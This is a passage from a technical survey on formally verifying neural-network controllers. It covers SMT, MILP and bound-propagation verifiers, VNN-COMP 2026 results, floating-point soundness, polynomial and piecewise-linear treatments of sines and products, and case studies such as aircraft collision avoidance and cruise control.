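SMT solvers also split ReLUs into cases, but they delay doing so. Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published the best-known early example, Reluplex, in 2017. It extends simplex, a standard algorithm for linear programs that keeps a trial value for every variable and repairs violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex treats the input and output of a ReLU as separate variables whose values may temporarily violate the ReLU relation, and it repairs these violations in the same way. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only if repeated repairs fail.

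Its main test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original runs took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query.

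Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex. Version 2.0 uses a different procedure by default. It adds up how far the ReLUs are from satisfying y = max(x, 0) and searches for values that bring the total to zero. When it has to split on a ReLU, it chooses the one with the largest effect on this total. Marabou also recomputes the network's bounds at every new point in the search, and it can pass a whole query to Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver. The difference between SMT and MILP tools is therefore smaller than it was in 2017.

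Users can add linear constraints to a Marabou query. Robotics researchers used this to look for endless loops in a navigation controller. They encoded several copies of the network, linked them by the robot's transition equations, and required the last state to equal the first. Marabou found loops that gradient-based searches had missed, and some loops of this kind also occurred in the real world.

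### Which conditions fit

Tjeng and colleagues require a network made of piecewise-linear layers and a property that combines linear conditions with "and" and "or". This covers more than it may seem to:

| Condition | Exact in MILP? | Encoding or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs lie in a box or polyhedron | Yes | Linear inequalities |
| x < −0.6 or x > 0.6 | Yes | A 0/1 variable selects the alternative |
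| Convolution, average pooling | Yes | Linear equations |
| Max pooling | Yes | One 0/1 variable per candidate |
| The network chooses action 3 | Yes | y₃ ≥ yⱼ for every other action j |
| The network chooses another action | Yes | yⱼ ≥ y₃ for at least one other j |
| v · c, or x² + y² < 1 | No | Products of unknowns |
| sin θ, sigmoid, tanh | No | Not made of finitely many linear pieces |

The two rows about actions use argmax, which selects the action with the largest output. Both conditions hold when outputs tie, so an exact query also needs the network's tie-breaking rule. Bollig, for example, takes the lowest-numbered tied output. This rule needs strict inequalities, which MILP solvers do not accept. Writing ≥ instead of > in a query can only add violations, so an "unsatisfiable" answer remains valid.

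Engineers can still bring sines and products into a MILP by enclosing them between piecewise-linear functions, but the query is then no longer exact.

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

A MILP solver solves a linear program at each branch, which becomes slow for large networks. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande et al.) states that MILP encodings do not scale to such networks. The strongest verifiers now use bound propagation instead, which takes less computation to bound each branch.

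Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, describe how it works. The verifier starts at the output and replaces each nonlinear operation by a linear bound until only the network's inputs are left. In the small network, it starts with y = h₁ + x₂. Because h₁ has a positive coefficient, an upper bound on y needs an upper bound on h₁, which is the line (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/3. Substituting it gives

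y ≤ (x₁ + 2x₂ + 2)/3,

which is at most 8/3 on the input box. This is the same limit as before, but it took only additions and multiplications . Since 8/3 is above 2.5, the verifier splits h₁ into on and off. It then gets a limit of 2 in each branch.

For lower bounds, the verifier can choose any slope α from 0 to 1, since h₁ ≥ α(x₁ − x₂) holds for all of them. Setting α = 1 gives y ≥ x₁, which guarantees only y ≥ 0, while α = 0 gives y ≥ x₂, which guarantees y ≥ 1. The α-CROWN method adjusts all such slopes to get the best bound.

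Its extension β-CROWN tightens the bounds by also using the constraint that each split adds. In the branch where h₁ is on, y = x₁, and the box alone again guarantees only y ≥ 0. But this branch also requires x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, so subtracting β(x₁ − x₂) from y gives a valid lower bound for any β ≥ 0. With β = 1 the bound is x₂, which is at least 1. The verifier α,β-CROWN is named after these two parameters.

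### Smooth activations, products and sines

Splitting a ReLU at zero leaves two straight lines, but no split does this for a sigmoid or a sine. Shi and colleagues' GenBaB, now part of α,β-CROWN, can split a neuron's range at any point. It chooses the point that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower bounding lines on the two sides. This search would be slow during verification, so GenBaB does it once per network beforehand and stores the results in a table. It handles products of two variables similarly.

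The next table shows how much branching helped. Apart from the power-grid row, the queries are about small changes to images, and Shi and colleagues had already removed the easy ones and those with a known violation.

| Network | Queries | Proved without branching | Proved with GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, 4 layers of 100 | 100 | 4 | 60 |
| Sigmoid, 4 layers of 100 | 100 | 28 | 58 |
| Sigmoid, 4 layers of 500 | 100 | 16 | 24 |
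| Tanh, 6 layers of 100 | 100 | 6 | 10 |
| Small vision transformer | 67 | 1 | 49 |
| Power-grid planner | 22 | 16 | 22 |

The gains are much smaller for some of the larger networks. The power-grid case is closest to a control problem because its queries contain the physical constraints on the network's plan, which involve sines, squares and products.

Each split narrows the gap between the lines without closing it. Enough splits will prove the claim if the true maximum is strictly below the limit, but the search may never end if the maximum equals the limit. GenBaB therefore does not resolve the open decidability questions about exponentials and sines.

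### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP's main track had 24 benchmarks in 2026, up from the 16 that Kaulen and colleagues report for 2025. Thirteen tools competed on 3,373 queries. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, so the highest possible score was 2,400. The table shows the top four tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic one.

| Tool | Main method | Score | Queries solved | Of these, proved safe |
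|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Bound propagation with branch and bound | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | Several methods, including branch and bound and MILP | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 |
| PyRAT | Propagation of sets, with branch and bound | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 |
| NeuralSAT | SMT-style search with bounds on the network | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 |
| SuperSimple | Search for violations, then bound propagation without branching | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 |

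SuperSimple uses the same bound-propagation library as α,β-CROWN but proved only about a quarter as many queries safe. Much of the difference probably comes from branching, although SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor. α,β-CROWN still uses MILP for smaller networks. Marabou, which came second in 2023, did not take part. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

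The tools differed most on a benchmark of 80 queries about the stability of a quadrotor controller, with a small ReLU network in place of the physics. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80, and no other tool solved more than nine.

### How far to trust the answers

The big-M encoding is mathematically exact, but most MILP solvers use floating-point arithmetic and accept a z that is only close to 0 or 1. Suppose the tolerance is 10⁻⁵ and u = 1000. The solver can then set z = 10⁻⁵ and treat the neuron as off, while y ≤ u·z still allows an output of 0.01. If the next layer multiplies this output by 100, the error becomes 1. Tight bounds help too, since with u = 3 the output could be at most 0.00003.

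This error only adds behaviour, so it can cause a spurious counterexample but not a false proof. Other rounding errors are more dangerous because they may lead the solver to discard a branch that contains a real violation. This can happen if rounding makes l or u slightly too tight, or makes a solvable linear program look unsolvable.

There is evidence that verifiers make mistakes. Shi and colleagues point to a published result in which Marabou verified 96 of 100 images for a sigmoid network, although an attack had shown that at most 92 could be safe. In the 2026 competition, even α,β-CROWN received one penalty, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

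In a benchmark on adaptive cruise control, at least one of the 50 queries earned points both for a proof of safety and for a violation. α,β-CROWN got credit for proving 34 queries safe and Vibecheck for finding violations in 17, which adds up to 51. The rules allow this overlap when a counterexample misses the output condition by no more than 10⁻⁴. Such a counterexample earns full points but does not count against another tool's proof.

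One remedy is to use a MILP solver, such as the exact version of SCIP, that works with fractions instead of rounded numbers, but this is slower.

Another is to have the solver produce a proof that a simpler program can check. In the small network, the branch with z = 1 contains the constraints y ≥ 2.5, y = h₁ + x₂, h₁ ≤ x₁ − x₂ and x₁ ≤ 2. Adding them up gives 2.5 ≤ 2, which is false, so the branch has no solution. In general, one first multiplies each constraint by a suitable number, and the list of these multipliers is called a Farkas certificate. Every unsolvable system of linear inequalities has one. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out that checking a certificate in exact fractions does not depend on the solver's tolerances. The checking time grows linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions.

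Marabou can produce such proofs for whole queries. Each proof is a tree that records the splits, with a certificate at the end of every branch and a justification for each bound derived from a ReLU. Marabou produced proofs for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries, and these proofs had more than 1.46 million branch ends in total. Proof production does not yet work with some of Marabou's features, such as parallel solving. VNN-COMP does not require proofs of safety, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal.

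Even a checked proof usually leaves out the rounding in the deployed network, which can make the output depend on the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which in double precision comes to 0 when computed from left to right, but to the correct answer, 1, when the subtraction is done first. Two processors that add up a neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore produce different actions from the same weights.

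A few tools account for rounding, including PyRAT when it runs on a CPU. In a neural feedback system, one can also bound the rounding error in the actions, multiply the bound by the matrix B and add the result to the disturbance set E, as with the Euler error. The proof then covers the deployed network too, but the larger disturbance set makes the claim harder to prove.

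## Polynomial conditions, and trigonometric ones rewritten as polynomials

A MILP cannot exactly express the term v · cos θ in the unicycle model. Polynomial arithmetic over the reals is decidable and allows products of variables. Polynomial constraints can also replace sines and cosines exactly, as long as the angle appears nowhere else in the query.

### Cosine and sine as two new variables

The simplest rewriting introduces a variable c for cos θ and a variable s for sin θ, with the constraint

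c² + s² = 1.

The pairs (c, s) that satisfy this constraint form the unit circle, so each is the cosine and sine of some angle. The new query therefore has a solution exactly when the old one does. The unicycle's position updates become x + 0.2 · v · c and y + 0.2 · v · s, which are polynomials of degree 2.

Conditions on the angle itself can often be rewritten too. The unicycle's goal requires θ to lie between −0.06 and 0.06, which becomes c ≥ cos 0.06, or about 0.9982. The two conditions differ only when the car has made full turns. After one full turn, θ is near 2π, which meets the new condition but not the original one.

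Sums of angles need the addition formulas. If a sensor on the car points at an angle φ to the car's heading, with cosine c₂ and sine s₂, its direction in the plane is given by

cos(θ + φ) = c · c₂ − s · s₂ and sin(θ + φ) = s · c₂ + c · s₂.

Applying the formulas repeatedly handles 2θ, 3θ and so on, but it does not help with a query that contains both cos θ and cos(√2 · θ), because no polynomial equation links these two functions.

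Robot arms fit this pattern well because the position of any point on an arm with hinges and sliding joints is a sum of products of constants, slide lengths, and sines and cosines of the joint angles. *Certifying Bimanual RRT Motion Plans in a Second* (Amice, Werner and Tedrake, 2023) uses this fact.

The rewriting also works for continuous motion. If the heading turns at rate ω, then c changes at the rate −ω · s and s at the rate ω · c, so the equations of motion are polynomial. The constraint stays true because c² + s² changes at the rate 2c · (−ω · s) + 2s · (ω · c) = 0. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot's heading by such a unit vector, and proves that the robot never hits a stationary obstacle and is at rest whenever a moving obstacle hits it.

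Forward Euler integration of these equations breaks the constraint, because each step multiplies c² + s² by 1 + (ω · Δt)². With ω = 1 and steps of 0.2, the direction vector is about 2.7 times too long after 50 steps, so the simulated car moves too fast by the same factor. The discrete unicycle avoids this problem by updating θ and then taking the cosine, but that creates another difficulty, described below.

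### The half-angle substitution

A second rewriting needs only one new variable, t = tan(θ/2), and no extra constraint:

cos θ = (1 − t²)/(1 + t²) and sin θ = 2t/(1 + t²).

At the unicycle's starting angle of 2.1, t is about 1.743, and the formulas give −0.505 and 0.863 as they should. To remove the fractions, one multiplies by 1 + t², which is always positive and so never reverses an inequality. The condition x + 0.2 · v · cos θ > 0.6 becomes

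(x − 0.6) · (1 + t²) + 0.2 · v · (1 − t²) > 0.

Compared with the version that uses c and s, the substitution saves a variable and an equation but raises the degree from 2 to 3.

The substitution also loses the angle θ = π. Geometrically, t is the slope of a line through the point (−1, 0) of the unit circle, and the line meets the circle again at (cos θ, sin θ). For θ = π, that second point would be (−1, 0) itself, so the line would have to be vertical, and a vertical line has no slope. An "unsatisfiable" answer therefore does not cover a car that points at exactly 180 degrees. A second query with c = −1 and s = 0 checks that case.

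The gap matters for some robots. *Robots, computer algebra and eight connected components* (2020) examines whether an arm can move between two positions without passing through a singular position, where it loses a direction of motion. For one of the joints, the analysis has to include paths on which t passes through infinity.

Angles near π also cause trouble for the substitution t = tan(θ/2). Between θ = 0 and θ = 0.1, t rises by 0.05, but between θ = 3.0 and θ = 3.1 it rises by 34. *Planning Shorter Paths in Graphs of Convex Sets* (2024) warns that a planner which measures distance in t will choose needlessly long paths there. A verifier that splits the range of t into equal parts would likewise put most of them within a few degrees of π.

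Amice and colleagues accept this distortion because most industrial arms have a limited joint range. They plan the motion in t from the start, as a polynomial function of time. Each collision check then asks whether certain polynomials in one variable stay nonnegative between time 0 and time 1. A certificate for this writes the polynomial as a combination of squares. For example,

1 + τ − τ² = 1² + τ · (1 − τ) · 1²

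cannot be negative for τ between 0 and 1, since no term on the right is negative there. Amice and colleagues certified a plan for two arms with 12 joints in just over a second. *Certified Polyhedral Decompositions of Collision-Free Configuration Space* (2023) uses the same substitution for whole regions of joint positions. Polynomials in several variables are harder to certify because there is no explicit limit on the degree that a certificate may need.

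### When the angle also appears outside

Neither robotics paper has a neural network that takes the joint angles as input, but the unicycle's network takes θ. The query therefore needs θ for the network and c and s for the motion. The constraint linking them, c = cos θ, is transcendental, so the rewriting does not help.

Dropping this link and keeping only c² + s² = 1 gives a sound relaxation, but it allows false states in which the network receives one heading while the car moves in another direction. For example, from x = 9.5 and y = −4.5 at speed 1.5, the real car reaches a single point after one step, while the relaxed car can reach any point on a circle of radius 0.3 around its starting position.

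This makes the reach condition unprovable. The solver can produce a spurious counterexample by choosing c and s at every step so that the car moves directly away from the origin, however the network steers. Claims that depend only on distance covered can still be proved. For example, if the speed never exceeds 2, then c² + s² = 1 guarantees that the car stays within 20 units of its start for all 50 steps.

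A better remedy is to train the network to take c and s as inputs instead of θ. In the discrete unicycle, however, the steering action u causes the same problem. The next heading is θ + 0.2 · u, so the addition formulas require cos(0.2 · u) and sin(0.2 · u), but u also appears outside a sine or cosine, as an output of the network's linear layers. If the network instead chooses among finitely many steering actions, such as −1, 0 and 1, these cosines and sines become constants. The constants for −1 and 1 are irrational, so a rigorous query has to allow for their rounding error.

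Another option is to remove the sine from the plant. Ladner and colleagues report that VNN-COMP's quadrotor benchmark does this by using a ReLU network trained to imitate the equations of motion. A proof about this network applies to the quadrotor's original equations only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

### Why general solvers struggle with the network

When all the conditions are polynomial, the network can be written as polynomials too. A ReLU with input x and output y satisfies

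y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y · (y − x) = 0,

and no other value of y does. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) joins an exact description of this kind to polynomial plant dynamics. The whole loop is then one polynomial problem, but every neuron adds a variable, and the cost of exact polynomial methods rises steeply with the number of variables.

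Teuber and colleagues tested how general solvers cope with this. Their example is adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another one on a straight road. Let p be the gap and v the speed at which it closes. In the paper's units, the car can brake at 100 and chooses a new acceleration at least every 0.1 units of time. Stopping the approach takes a distance of v²/200, so the car can still avoid a crash if p ≥ v²/200. Keeping its speed until the next decision is allowed only if

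p − 0.1 · v > v²/200.

These conditions come from a control envelope, a rule that lists the safe actions in each state and is proved safe before any network is considered. The solver searches for a state with p ≥ v²/200 in which the network outputs an action that the envelope forbids.

None of the six general solvers gave an answer for a network of 256 ReLUs. Mathematica ran out of memory, while dReal, cvc5 and MathSAT reached the 12-hour limit. Z3 and its variant Z3++ returned "unknown". Teuber and colleagues' own tool, N³V, found a violation in 87 seconds.

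### Mosaic step by step

N³V implements an algorithm called Mosaic, which relies mainly on a verifier for linear conditions and uses exact polynomial reasoning only on small pieces of the problem.

Mosaic first bounds the polynomials by linear functions. For v between 0 and 100, one pair of bounds is

0.5 · v − 12.5 ≤ v²/200 ≤ 0.5 · v.

A gap of at least 0.5 · v therefore guarantees p ≥ v²/200, and a gap below 0.5 · v − 12.5 means the condition fails. N³V computes such piecewise-linear bounds with OVERT. Mosaic adds them to the query as implications and keeps the original polynomial, so the enlarged query has the same solutions. It also uses the same bounds for both regions, p ≥ v²/200 and p < v²/200. If it approximated the regions separately, both approximations would include the undecided band between the lines, and the verifier would search that band twice. With many polynomials, this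 duplication can grow exponentially.

Next, Mosaic splits the input space. The query may combine its conditions with "and", "or" and "not" in any arrangement, but linear verifiers take a single input region and a list of unsafe output regions. Mosaic searches over true/false values for combinations of linear input conditions that can hold together. Each combination defines one region, which Teuber and colleagues call an *azulejo*, after the painted tiles. Mosaic then collects all the unsafe outputs for that region into one query. The regions do not overlap, so the linear verifier never explores the same inputs twice. For the cruise-control network, 20 queries replaced up to 2,400 combinations of conditions.

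The linear verifier then ignores the polynomials and looks for violations of each linear query. N³V uses nnenum, which can list all the violations region by region. Within each region, every ReLU stays either on or off, so the network is a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant). Other complete linear verifiers can also list the violations if one excludes the region of each violation found and calls the verifier again.

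Finally, an SMT solver tests each counterexample region against the original polynomials. Suppose that on one such piece, with v between 20 and 80, the network keeps its speed exactly when p > 0.5 · v + 1. The envelope forbids this if p ≤ 0.1 · v + v²/200, which the linear bounds relax to p ≤ 0.6 · v. The linear verifier would report, for example, v = 50 and p = 28, since 28 is above 26 and below 30. A real violation would need

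0.5 · v + 1 < p ≤ 0.1 · v + v²/200,

which is possible only if v² − 80 · v − 200 > 0. That is false for every v from 20 to 80, so the counterexample is spurious and Mosaic discards the region. If the piece extended to v = 90, the test would find a real violation, such as p = 48. The gap would shrink to 39 before the next decision, but the car would need 40.5 to stop.

The SMT solver had only two unknowns here, p and v. The network's outputs are affine functions of its inputs on the piece, so substituting these functions for the outputs eliminates the hidden neurons. The exact test therefore never has more variables than the network has inputs, regardless of the number of neurons.

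Teuber and colleagues prove that Mosaic is sound and complete for polynomial conditions on piecewise-linear networks with bounded inputs and outputs, but N³V supports only ReLU networks.

### The cost of the exact step

Let M be the number of elementary conditions in the query, N the number of ReLUs and I the number of inputs. Teuber and colleagues give these worst-case bounds, both of which assume cylindrical algebraic decomposition for the polynomial part:

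- With Mosaic: 2^(M + N + 2^I).
- With the whole network encoded as polynomials: 2^(M + 2^(N + I)).

For a network with 270 ReLUs and three inputs, N and I contribute 270 + 8 = 278 to the first exponent and 2²⁷³ to the second. The theoretical difference depends on the method, because a single exponential algorithm can also solve a query with only "there is" quantifiers. Mosaic's own bound is still exponential in the number of ReLUs, but the verifier usually finds far fewer pieces than the bound allows because most ReLUs do not change state within a given region.

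The linear bounds are not needed for correctness, but they can save time. On the cruise-control network, N³V took 228 seconds without them and discarded 5,658 spurious regions. With the coarsest bounds, it took 87 seconds and discarded 1,889. The next two finer settings took longer than the coarsest (300 and 139 seconds), perhaps because finer bounds create more queries.

About 3% of this network's inputs led to unsafe actions. Teuber and colleagues retrained it twice, starting some of the training runs inside the counterexample regions. N³V then proved the new network safe in 124 seconds, except for a small set of states with gaps of at most 0.08, which an emergency brake could handle.

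### Aircraft collision avoidance

The largest experiment concerns networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. In a near mid-air collision, the two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Each previous advisory has its own network, with six layers of 45 neurons, which selects one of nine new advisories.

The queries contained up to 112 elementary conditions. They covered height differences of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second, and times to a possible collision between 6 and 40 seconds. The table gives Teuber and colleagues' results. Its fifth column shows the maximum number of combinations of conditions that a naive expansion could produce.

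| Previous advisory | Verdict | Hours | Counterexample regions | Naive combinations | Mosaic's queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | None | 117.5 million | 1,700 |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | None | 88.9 million | 1,800 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 | 451.3 billion | 12,500 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 | 374.4 billion | 13,100 |
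| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 | 9.1 trillion | 18,600 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 | 18.2 trillion | 21,800 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 | 39.0 trillion | 19,000 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 | 19.4 trillion | 18,600 |

In the unsafe cases, most of the time went into listing every counterexample region. The first one appeared after 0.04 to 1.39 hours. In one example, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network reversed this to a descend advisory, and a near collision followed six seconds later.

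For the "do not climb" network, the linear bounds alone produced counterexamples, and the exact step with the SMT solver was needed to show that all of them were spurious.

The two safe verdicts apply only when the other aircraft is in level flight. When Teuber and colleagues let it climb or descend, a partial search found violations for both networks too, assuming the advised vertical speeds are relative to the other aircraft. The verdicts also don't cover the advisory "clear of conflict", which means that the pilot doesn't need to act, so a network that wrongly issues it could still pass.

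These networks have 270 ReLUs each and are far smaller than the image classifiers that Tjeng and colleagues verified, but N³V had to cover the full range of inputs rather than small changes to single images.

### Networks that pass their tests

Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer a Zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind. The Zeppelin had no crashes in a test of 30,000 time steps, but N³V found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The test drew gusts at random, and the dangerous sequences were too rare to appear. The analysis took 4.1 hours, with a limit of four seconds for each exact test. It confirmed violations in 72 regions but left others unconfirmed, so in practice Mosaic's completeness depends on how much time the SMT solver is given.

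*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies N³V to a car that follows others on a single highway lane. The network chooses between braking, keeping its speed and accelerating. The condition, again polynomial, is that the two cars' stopping positions must be at least one car length apart even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can.

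N³V found 14,917 counterexample regions for the first network in 3.6 hours. Prebet and colleagues started simulations from these regions and saw 538 crashes in the standard traffic simulator, all avoidable by braking. When the front car made an emergency stop, there were 3,593 crashes. The simulated cars seldom brake hard, so this situation was rare in training.

They then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, in traffic where emergency stops were common. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs behind a braking car, but N³V found 11,059 counterexample regions in 1.9 hours. Simulations started in those regions produced 4,852 crashes in standard traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car.

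In 221 of the simulated cases, the car crashed even when it made an emergency stop, although the proof of the envelope rules out such crashes. The simulator's Euler integration caused them, and they disappeared with a smaller time step. In almost all of these cases, however, the network's own choice of action still led to a crash.

Cruise control, vertical collision avoidance and single-lane driving all involve motion along a line, so their conditions contain no angles. N³V could in principle handle a turning car whose network takes c and s as inputs and outputs one of a few steering actions, by adding the polynomial condition c² + s² = 1. The unicycle's network takes θ itself as an input, so verifying it requires a non-polynomial condition, and Teuber and colleagues leave such conditions to future work.

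## Piecewise-linear enclosures of sines and products

The unicycle's network takes the angle θ itself as an input, so the system cannot be rewritten exactly with polynomials. One can still verify it by replacing the exact equation c = cos θ with two bounds made of straight segments, one below the cosine curve and one above it. This pair is called a piecewise-linear enclosure, and because it is piecewise linear, it fits into the same MILP as the ReLU network.

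### Secants and tangents

OVERT, the algorithm that N³V uses to bound its polynomials, builds enclosures for functions of one variable, including sines, exponentials, logarithms and powers. It first cuts the interval wherever the second derivative is zero, so that the curve bends in only one direction on each part (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, *OVERT*, 2021). For cos θ, whose second derivative is −cos θ, the cuts come at π/2, 3π/2 and so on.

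Between 0 and π/2 the cosine is concave (it bends downwards), so a secant, the straight line between two points of the curve, lies below the curve and a tangent lies above it. Where the curve is convex, as between π/2 and 3π/2, secants give the upper bound and tangents give the lower bound.

On the interval from 0 to π/2, a single secant is the line 1 − 2θ/π. It is furthest from the curve where the two have the same slope, at θ ≈ 0.69. The cosine there is 0.77 and the secant 0.56, so the error is 0.21. Cutting the interval at π/4 and using two secants reduces the largest error to 0.07. In general, a secant over an interval of width h is off by at most

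h²/8 · (largest absolute value of the second derivative).

For the cosine, the last factor is at most 1, so the formula bounds the error by 0.31 with one piece and 0.08 with two. Doubling the number of pieces divides this bound by four. A full turn of θ needs about 71 equal pieces to bring the error below 0.001.

OVERT uses unequal pieces, placing the breakpoints to minimize the area between the segments and the curve. The area is smallest when the slope of the curve at each breakpoint equals the slope of the line between the two neighbouring breakpoints. With one breakpoint between 0 and π/2, the best position is again θ ≈ 0.69, and the largest error falls from 0.070 to 0.056. For the upper bound, OVERT can use the tangents at the two ends, 1 and π/2 − θ, which meet at θ ≈ 0.57, 0.16 above the curve.

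A numerical solver computes the breakpoints and may place them slightly wrong. Such errors make the enclosure looser but still sound, because every secant of a concave curve lies below the curve. OVERT also moves both bounds slightly outwards to allow for rounding.

### From segments to binary variables

Each segment holds only on its own part of the interval, so the MILP has to know which part θ is in. Take the two secants with breakpoints 0, π/4 and π/2, where the cosine is 1, 0.7071 and 0. One way to encode them gives each breakpoint a weight and each segment a variable that is 0 or 1:

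- λ₀ + λ₁ + λ₂ = 1, with no weight negative;
- θ = λ₁ · π/4 + λ₂ · π/2;
- c ≥ λ₀ + 0.7071 · λ₁;
- b₁ + b₂ = 1, λ₀ ≤ b₁ and λ₂ ≤ b₂, with b₁ and b₂ in {0, 1}.

If b₁ = 1, then λ₂ = 0 and the point lies on the first segment; if b₂ = 1, it lies on the second. When the solver relaxes b₁ and b₂ to fractions, it can reach θ = π/4 by putting half the weight on each end, and the bound drops from 0.7071 to 0.5. This is the same bound the single secant gives, and branching recovers the better one. The tangents need no binary variables because c ≤ 1 and c ≤ π/2 − θ hold on both segments.

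With m pieces, this encoding uses m binary variables. Numbering the pieces in binary reduces this to log₂ m, rounded up, so 1,000 pieces need only ten variables. The time falls by a smaller proportion. In a unicycle test in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, by Akinwande and colleagues, the compact version took 1,634 seconds instead of 1,949.

### Products

After enclosing the cosine, a verifier still has to enclose the product v · c. OVERTVerify, which Sidrane and colleagues built on OVERT, rewrites the product using functions of one variable through the identity v · c = exp(log v + log c). Because the logarithm is defined only for positive numbers, OVERTVerify first has to shift and rescale both variables. It then encloses two logarithms and an exponential.

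The McCormick inequalities, which Garth McCormick published in 1976, bound the product directly. Suppose v lies between v₁ and v₂, and c between c₁ and c₂. Then (v − v₁) · (c − c₁) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives a lower bound on z = v · c that is linear in v and c, and the other three corners of the box give similar bounds:

- z ≥ v₁ · c + c₁ · v − v₁ · c₁
- z ≥ v₂ · c + c₂ · v − v₂ · c₂
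- z ≤ v₁ · c + c₂ · v − v₁ · c₂
- z ≤ v₂ · c + c₁ · v − v₂ · c₁

The error of the first bound is exactly (v − v₁) · (c − c₁), and that of the second is (v₂ − v) · (c₂ − c). The smaller error is largest at the center of the box, where both errors equal a quarter of the product of the two widths. The tighter of the two upper bounds has the same maximum error.

How much this matters depends on the size of the box. At the unicycle's start, the range of v has width 0.01 and that of cos θ has width 0.0086, so the error in the product is at most about 0.00002. If v can be anything from 0 to 2 and θ can take a full turn, both widths are 2 and the error can reach 1. The true product then lies between −2 and 2, so the inequalities constrain it only loosely. Cutting each range into ten parts reduces the error to 0.01 but creates 100 boxes to consider.

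### One step of the unicycle

The car starts with x between 9.5 and 9.55, v between 1.5 and 1.51, and θ between 2.1 and 2.11. Over this range of θ, the cosine is convex and its second derivative is about 0.51. A single secant is off by at most 0.0000064, so one piece is enough.

The cosine lies between −0.5135 and −0.5048. The product v · c is lowest when the car is fastest and c is lowest, at −0.7753, and highest at −0.7573. Adding 0.2 times these values to x gives

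9.345 ≤ x′ ≤ 9.399

to three decimals. The same calculation with the sine puts y′ between −4.243 and −4.189. The enclosure costs almost nothing here because secants are exact at their ends and the McCormick inequalities are exact at the corners of the box. For θ and v, the solver has to minimise and maximise over the MILP of the network.

The resulting box contains states that the car cannot reach. The car must start with θ = 2.1 to reach x′ = 9.399, but with θ = 2.11 to reach y′ = −4.243. It cannot do both, yet the box includes the corner where x′ = 9.399 and y′ = −4.243, so a solver that starts the second step from this box has to consider that corner. The excess is only a few thousandths after one step, but it compounds over later steps.

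### What the solver's answer means

Enclosures only add behaviour, so an "unsatisfiable" result is still a proof for the discrete system, but a satisfying point may be spurious. Suppose v ranges from 0 to 2, θ ranges over a full turn, and a wall stands 0.1 to the right of the car. With v = 1 and θ = π/2, the real car moves straight up and misses the wall. The McCormick inequalities allow v · c to be 1 instead of 0, so the relaxed car moves 0.2 to the right and hits it. Replaying the point with the original equations shows that this counterexample is spurious. Halving both ranges limits the error in x to at most 0.05 per step, which removes this particular violation.

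To compute a box, a MILP solver minimises x while tracking the best value it has found and a proven lower bound. The true minimum may lie anywhere between the two, especially if the solver stops early. Sidrane and colleagues therefore use the lower bound, which makes the box slightly larger but keeps it sound.

### One step at a time or several at once

Unrolling several steps into one MILP avoids the unreachable corners of the intermediate boxes. The MILP still needs those boxes because enclosing cos θ at step 7, for example, requires a range for θ at that step.

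Sidrane and colleagues combine the two by computing boxes one step at a time, then solving an unrolled problem over the whole block of steps to get a tighter box at its end. The next block starts from that box. They tested this on a pendulum whose angle must stay above −0.2167 radians for 25 steps. For a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, going step by step took less than four minutes but could not prove this requirement. Adding unrolled problems that ended at steps 10, 20 and 25 took just under 12 minutes and proved it.

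Another option is to check directly whether any state at step t violates the condition, without computing the final box. For a smaller pendulum network, this took 77 seconds instead of 99. For the TORA benchmark, a cart on a spring steadied by a rotating weight, it took 79 seconds instead of 232. The nonlinear solver dReal, which accepts sines directly, needed 3.5 hours for the same TORA query and did not finish the pendulum query in 12 hours.

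Sidrane and colleagues also compared OVERTVerify with NNV, a set-propagation tool. Such tools push a whole set of states through the network and the plant, step after step, rather than posing an optimisation problem. On the pendulum, NNV finished in 483 seconds, but its sets were too loose to prove the claim. On TORA it ran out of time, probably because it splits a set whenever a ReLU can be either on or off. By the eighth step it had nearly two million pieces.

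### OvertPoly: bounds on a grid

OVERTVerify breaks v · cos θ into simple functions, and the solver recombines them. OvertPoly, from Akinwande and colleagues' *Polyhedral Enclosures*, builds one enclosure for the whole term as a function of θ and v.

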